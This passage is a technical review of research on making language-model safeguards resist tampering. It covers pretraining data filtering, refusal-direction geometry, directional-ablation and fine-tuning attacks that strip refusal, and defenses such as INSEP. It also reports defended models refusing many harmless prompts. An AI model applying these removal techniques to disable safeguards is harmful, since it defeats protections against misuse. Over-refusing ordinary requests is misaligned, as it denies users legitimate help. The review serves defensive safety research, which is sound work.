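The most durable safeguard in these studies removes dangerous text from the training data before the model can learn from it, rather than hiding the knowledge or making it hard to reach. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text about dangerous biology, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

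The filter had two stages. The first approved any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. The second was a small language model trained to identify which of the remaining documents were actually about the restricted topics. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the first had flagged.

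The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that the best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much, and that they observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. They left TAR out of the comparison because training it takes a lot of compute and easily goes wrong, and because it had proved weak in earlier retests.

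An attack using 300 million tokens is serious, but that is only about 0.05% of the text used to train these models. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of pretraining documents, or roughly 42 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. Much of that text was harmless, because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. The test shows that relearning takes a lot of training, but an attacker with more text or better-chosen text might still succeed.

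This durability is hard to attribute to the dimension of an encoding. A filtered model doesn't need a signal that makes it withhold knowledge of dangerous biology, so an attacker has no such signal, of any dimension, to remove. The difference in durability also cannot have come from extra capacity, because the filtered and unfiltered models had the same architecture, number of parameters and amount of training text.

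A simpler explanation is that the attacker has to supply more information. Turning off refusal changes one general behavior, and a few examples may be enough to show the model what to do. Restoring 10,000 missing facts requires providing those facts, or enough related material for the model to infer them. Changing the optimizer or training schedule can't recover something the model never learned. Retraining may well change the weights in many directions, but those directions would correspond to the missing knowledge rather than to a safeguard.

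Researchers could test this account by fine-tuning a filtered model on harmless text. If the account is right, this should restore little of the missing knowledge, although such fine-tuning restored much of it in the TAR model. If the knowledge did return, some of it must have passed through the filter.

Data filtering is therefore a counterexample to the broad claim that every robust safeguard uses much of a model's capacity. It doesn't show whether robust refusal does, because refusal has to work in a model that still contains harmful knowledge. Filtering also can't prevent harm that requires no special knowledge, such as writing threats.

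Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing knowledge in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Adding a safeguard that scrambles activations on harmful text helped, but no combination they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

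## Experiments that change how many dimensions refusal uses

A few studies have measured how many directions refusal uses or tried to change that number. These studies come closest to testing the claim that a robust safeguard needs many dimensions, because tampering tests show which safeguards fail but rarely measure how many directions a safeguard uses.

### How many directions control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it toward three goals. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions disabled refusal about as well as averaged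 ones and did less damage. On the truthfulness test, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model normally scored 61.1, compared with 52.8 without its averaged direction and 56.7 without the optimized one.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A concept cone contains every direction made by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular directions. In two dimensions it is a quarter of the plane, like the compass bearings between north and east. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found refusal cones of up to five dimensions. As they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from a cone worked poorly, especially in small models. They suggest that larger models have more room for such directions, since activations have 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1,536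 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

Removing any one direction in a five-dimensional cone is supposed to be enough to disable refusal. The extra dimensions therefore give an attacker more directions to choose from, and they aren't backups that the attacker also has to remove.

Such a cone could come from a model whose refusal depends on a single direction. Suppose harmful requests produce an activation of length 1 along a direction w, and the model refuses if the component along w exceeds 0.85. Removing a direction at an angle φ to w from the activation leaves a component of 1 − cos²φ along w. If w runs through the middle of a cone with N perpendicular edges, removing one edge leaves 1 − 1/N, or 0.8 for N = 5. Every other direction in the cone is closer to w, so removing it leaves even less. Removing any direction in the cone therefore brings the component below 0.85 and stops refusal.

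Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether the directions were independent. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because the model's layers are nonlinear. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. The researchers therefore introduced a stricter test than perpendicularity: two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer examined.

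Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that approximately met this standard. Each was independent of the averaged direction and of all those found before it. The later ones were less effective, but still better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, attacks that removed more of the independent directions at once succeeded more often, and those that removed four or more succeeded more often than removing the averaged direction.

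They conclude that several distinct mechanisms control refusal. But their definition covers how strongly each direction appears in the activations, not how later layers use it. If a later layer adds the directions' contributions and compares the total with a threshold, removing more directions will lower the total further, even though the readout is one-dimensional. The study of 11 refusal categories is consistent with this, since steering along any category's direction had much the same effect.

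### Why refusals share a direction

Labunets traced the shared direction to the first word of the refusals used in training. A language model has an output vector for every token. The better a token's vector matches the final activation, the more probable the token becomes. When training on the first token of a refusal, the gradient with respect to the final activation is

gradient = average output vector under the model's current predictions − output vector of the correct token

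Training moves the activation toward the correct token's vector and away from those of the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry", every example pushes the activation toward the same vector, so the gradients concentrate around one direction unless the model's predictions differ greatly between examples. Refusals with different openings push the activation in different directions.

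Labunets proved a lemma about the training targets. Take a matrix with one row for each refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of that refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. The stable rank of this matrix is

stable rank = 1 / (frequency of the most common first token)

No row has a 1 in more than one column, so the columns are perpendicular and their lengths are the singular values. A column with c ones has length √c, so the squared singular values add up to the number of refusals, and the largest is the count of the most common token. Dividing the number of refusals by that count gives the lemma.

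The stable rank is 1 if 80 refusals all begin the same way, and 8 if they use eight openings ten times each. But if half the refusals begin with "I", it is only 2, however varied the other half is. Adding a few unusual refusals to a large set of standard ones would therefore barely change the stable rank.

The lemma covers only the targets. To connect them to the activations, Labunets proved that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one changes its stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the invertible matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any direction. This bound is too loose to be useful. A linear map fitted between the gradients at the last layer and those at layer 7 had a condition number of about 15 on the directions it covered, which allows the stable rank to change by a factor of more than 200. In practice, when Labunets paired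 the same 80 prompts with different numbers of openings, the gradients' stable rank was about twice as high at layer 7 as at the last layer.

Refusal in OLMo-2 1B was concentrated in a few dimensions. Across seven sets of 60 prompts, the shifts in activation from the harmless average had stable ranks of about 1 to 3. Single training steps on the first tokens of refusals produced activation changes with a similar stable rank. On average, these changes aligned with the refusal direction, while steps on random text or harmful answers moved activations in the opposite direction. After subtracting the averages, the remaining directions in the prompt shifts and the training changes overlapped only partly, so the training steps do not fully explain the refusal shifts.

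### Raising the rank with varied openings

Labunets first compared nine groups of 80 harmful prompts without any further training. The prompts came from a dataset that pairs each one with a refusal. The model refused equally often in every group, but the dataset's refusals began with 1 to 16 different tokens, depending on the group. In groups with more opening tokens, the stable rank was higher, and removing the refusal direction increased the harmfulness of the model's answers by less. However, the groups contained different prompts, so the prompts' subjects could explain some of the difference. The openings of the model's own refusals also varied much less than those in the dataset.

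In a fine-tuning experiment that used the same prompts for every copy of the model, Labunets trained separate copies to refuse 40 chemistry questions that the model normally answered. Each copy learned to use 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 refusal openings in nearly equal proportions. To compare the copies fairly, Labunets used the first checkpoint at which each refused at least 60% of the questions.

Copies trained with more openings had higher stable ranks in their middle and later layers and lost fewer refusals when the attack removed their refusal direction. In a separate comparison over the course of training, the largest drop in the refusal rate was 0.55 with eight openings and 0.375 with sixteen. In both cases, the drop was largest around the time refusal first reached its maximum and shrank with further training. Training length may therefore matter as well as the variety of refusals.

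This is the most direct evidence that refusal that uses more dimensions is harder to remove. It also separates the effect of dimensions from the effect of capacity, because the stable rank rose without adding parameters.

The experiment used one model with a billion parameters and only 40 prompts, all harmless questions about chemistry. The attack estimated its direction from the same prompts it was tested on, which favored the attacker, but it removed only that one direction. Varied openings could also help regardless of the stable rank of a model's activations, because a model that has learned sixteen ways to begin a refusal may still have another available after an attack suppresses "I'm sorry". Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense.

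### Training refusal to survive removal

A more obvious way to protect refusal is to train the model to refuse without its refusal direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with DeepRefusal, a method they introduce in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They calculate the model's refusal direction once, then remove it at random layers and token positions while fine-tuning the model to refuse anyway. In some examples, the model must also learn to refuse after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply. They report that DeepRefusal reduced the success of six kinds of attack by about 95% across four model families.

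A model can learn to refuse with one direction missing without using more dimensions for refusal. It could move the whole signal to a new perpendicular direction. Refusal would then survive removal of the old direction but fail if an attacker removed the new one, and its rank would stay at 1. Xie and colleagues tried updating the direction during training, but the new estimates were too unstable, so they kept the original. The reported gain in robustness therefore doesn't show that refusal gained dimensions.

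Re-estimating the direction after training is a better test. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, did this for two related methods, ART and ReFAT, on eight models. They scored the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1. When the attack removed one newly estimated direction, the average score was 0.46 for undefended models, 0.37 with ART and 0.64 with ReFAT. They had to rebuild both methods from the published descriptions, so the original versions might do better.

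Latent adversarial training does not target a particular direction. During training it adds damaging changes to the model's internal activations, and the model learns to behave well despite them. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected this to spread refusal out. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B using the differences in activation between 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The last column of the table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each version still refused after losing its own refusal direction:

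| Version | Variation along the strongest direction | Variation along the second direction | Refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Trained against changes to the vectors that represent the prompt | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | About 54% | About 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal instead of spreading it. If the percentages are shares of the squared singular values, the stable ranks are about 2.0, 2.3 and 1.8, in table order. In that case, the versions with higher stable rank were also more robust, as the claim predicts. But this comparison covers only three models, and the gap between 16.9% and 20.4% could be due to chance. The second version also kept almost twice as many refusals as the standard model with only a slightly higher stable rank, so something else probably accounts for most of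 its advantage.

The attack's effectiveness also depended on which model the direction came from. The version with latent adversarial training held up better when Abbas and colleagues removed directions taken from the other models. But removing its own direction was the most effective attack, even against those other models. Testing it only with the other models' directions would have overestimated its robustness.

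### Making the direction hard to find

INSEP, the method developed by Brugere and colleagues, tries to make the refusal direction impossible to estimate in the usual way. Its main training goal is to reduce separability, which measures how well the estimated direction distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones:

separability = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average components of harmful and harmless requests along the estimated direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. With averages of 3 and 1 and variances of 1, separability is 2. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 2.0 and the variances stay the same, separability falls to 0.005. Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering the measure simply by shrinking all its activations.

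At each step, INSEP selects and trains on the prompts that are easiest to separate. Other terms in the loss make the model keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The model must also refuse harmful requests when its answer has already begun with words of agreement.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks edited the weights to remove one or more directions, and the fifth supplied an agreeable opening for the answer. Because a broken model can look safe, they also checked whether answers were coherent, direct and free of needless refusals. The overall score multiplies one minus the harm score by the worst of these three measures and by the share of exam accuracy the model keeps:

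| Defense | Average harm | Average overall score | Overall score under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Representation rerouting, which redirects activations on harmful text | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Latent adversarial training, in a version aimed at particular harms | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Booster, designed to resist harmful fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
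| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| AMRA, which disguises refusal activations (seven models) | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

With latent adversarial training, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.003, but the usefulness checks showed that it also refused about 87% of harmless prompts. INSEP usually reduced usefulness much less. On Qwen2.5 7B, exam accuracy was 78.3% with INSEP and 78.2% without it. Its largest side effect was on Phi-4, where the refusal rate on harmless prompts chosen to trigger refusals rose from 10% to 22%. INSEP was least effective on Mistral 7B, where average harm was still 0.29.

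At one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the estimated direction ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time before INSEP training. After training, it did so 48.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. But another direction, calculated by taking the spread of the activations into account, still separated the two kinds of request 99.9% of the time, so the model had kept the information and a single dimension was still enough to read it.

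Removing this second direction did not disable refusal either. The harm score was 0.04, compared with 0.40 when the same attack targeted the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues infer that the second direction tracks what a prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse. Their results do not establish whether INSEP spread refusal over more directions or moved it to one that is harder to find. An attack that removed many directions at once raised average harm only slightly, from 0.08 to 0.11, so any extra directions were not easy to find with that method.

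INSEP may still depend on hiding a signal, as the classifier defenses with masked gradients did. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses a method like Wollschläger's to optimize a new direction on the defended model. A broader search already exposed weaknesses in INSEP. When the attacker on Llama 3.2 1B could also choose among the last five token positions, worst-case harm reached 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered worst-case harm to 0.13 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

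None of the seven defenses protected much against fine-tuning. After 100 fine-tuning steps on harmful examples, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it. Evidently, a defense that resists the removal of directions does not necessarily resist other kinds of tampering.

### What a rank-32 update implies

INSEP leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix it modifies. The adapter has rank 32, so for a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix it has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the full matrix. This appears to contradict the claim that a robust safeguard needs much of a model's capacity.

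But the rank of a weight update doesn't determine how many directions the resulting safeguard uses. Ordinary refusal training can change every weight in a model and still leave refusal under the control of one direction. Conversely, a model with 16 layers and two adapted matrices in each has 32 adapters. If each has rank 32, together they could write to as many as 32 × 32 = 1,024 directions, and later layers could spread the effect further. A small update could also connect refusal to computations that already use many dimensions. The adapter rank of 32 is therefore almost no evidence of how many directions refusal uses after INSEP.

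The adapter's size is better evidence about capacity. It shows that a model can become much more resistant to removing directions without many new parameters. But it doesn't show how much of the existing model the safeguard uses. INSEP starts from models that already recognize and refuse harmful requests, and this ability may draw on a large share of the network. The safeguard also still fails under fine-tuning, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim about tampering in general.

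Model size had little effect in the one family that Brugere and colleagues tested at two sizes. With INSEP, OLMo-2 had an average harm score of 0.06 at 1 billion parameters and 0.05 at 13 billion. The larger model's overall score was slightly lower, at 0.81 compared with 0.84. A defense limited by capacity should have improved more with size, but even the smaller model may have had more capacity than the defense needed.

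### The weakness of removing one direction

Almost all the evidence that higher rank makes refusal more robust comes from attacks that remove a single direction. If refusal depends on three directions and any one of them is enough, it will almost by definition survive when one is removed. But an attacker can estimate the other two from the same activations and remove all three.

Labunets did not study attacks that remove extra directions, noting that they would work only if those directions applied to new prompts and removing them did not degrade the model. The stable ranks were about 1 to 3, so removing a few directions might be enough, but the number of directions that affect refusal can't be determined from stable rank alone.

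Even a one-direction attack can be weak for reasons unrelated to rank. In tests by Brugere and colleagues, undefended Gemma 2 2B had a harm score of 0.12 after the standard removal attack. An automated attack that searched over the layer, the strength and the number of directions raised the score to 0.85. Anyone who ran only the first attack would have concluded that an ordinary model was robust. In the fine-tuning experiment with varied openings, the attack used the same layer for every copy. An adaptive evaluation would tune the attack for each copy, which might remove some of the advantage of higher rank.

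### A more decisive experiment

A better experiment would change the rank of refusal and little else. Researchers could train copies of one model without refusal training to refuse the same requests, adding a training term that holds the rank of the refusal signal at 1, 4, 16 or 64. Before any attack, the copies should refuse equally often, be equally capable in general and shift their activations by the same total length. Researchers would also need to remove directions in different combinations to check that each copy uses all of them, because a model can encode refusal in many directions but rely on only one, as the eight-direction example showed.

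The experiment also needs to control for the wording of refusals. Some copies should learn sixteen openings while their rank stays at 1, and others should learn a single opening while their rank rises. If the first group is more robust, varied wording helps without extra dimensions, and if the second group is more robust, the extra dimensions themselves help.

Model size and the overlap between refusal directions and useful abilities should each vary separately from rank. Using several model sizes from one family, trained on the same data, would test the part of the claim about capacity. Varying the overlap would test the rival explanation that overlap provides the protection. If it does, a rank-1 safeguard with heavy overlap should be harder to remove than a rank-16 safeguard with none.

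Researchers should adapt the attacks to each copy. For each copy, they would record how many directions they must remove to bring the refusal rate below, say, 10%, and how much general ability the model loses. They should estimate the directions on one set of prompts and test them on another, and also optimize directions by gradient descent. They should measure resistance to fine-tuning separately, since INSEP did well against the removal of directions but badly against fine-tuning.

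If the claim about dimensions is right, the attacks should break refusal in every rank-1 copy while leaving the model's abilities mostly intact. A rank-1 copy that withstood all these attacks would refute the claim. The results might also show that attackers must remove more directions as rank rises, but that this does no more damage to the model's abilities. Higher rank would then add some work for the attacker without making the stolen model less useful.

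Testing four ranks, three model sizes and two levels of overlap, with three random seeds each, would require 72 models, plus the controls for wording. Brugere and colleagues produced about 165 defended models for their comparison, so an experiment of this size is feasible.
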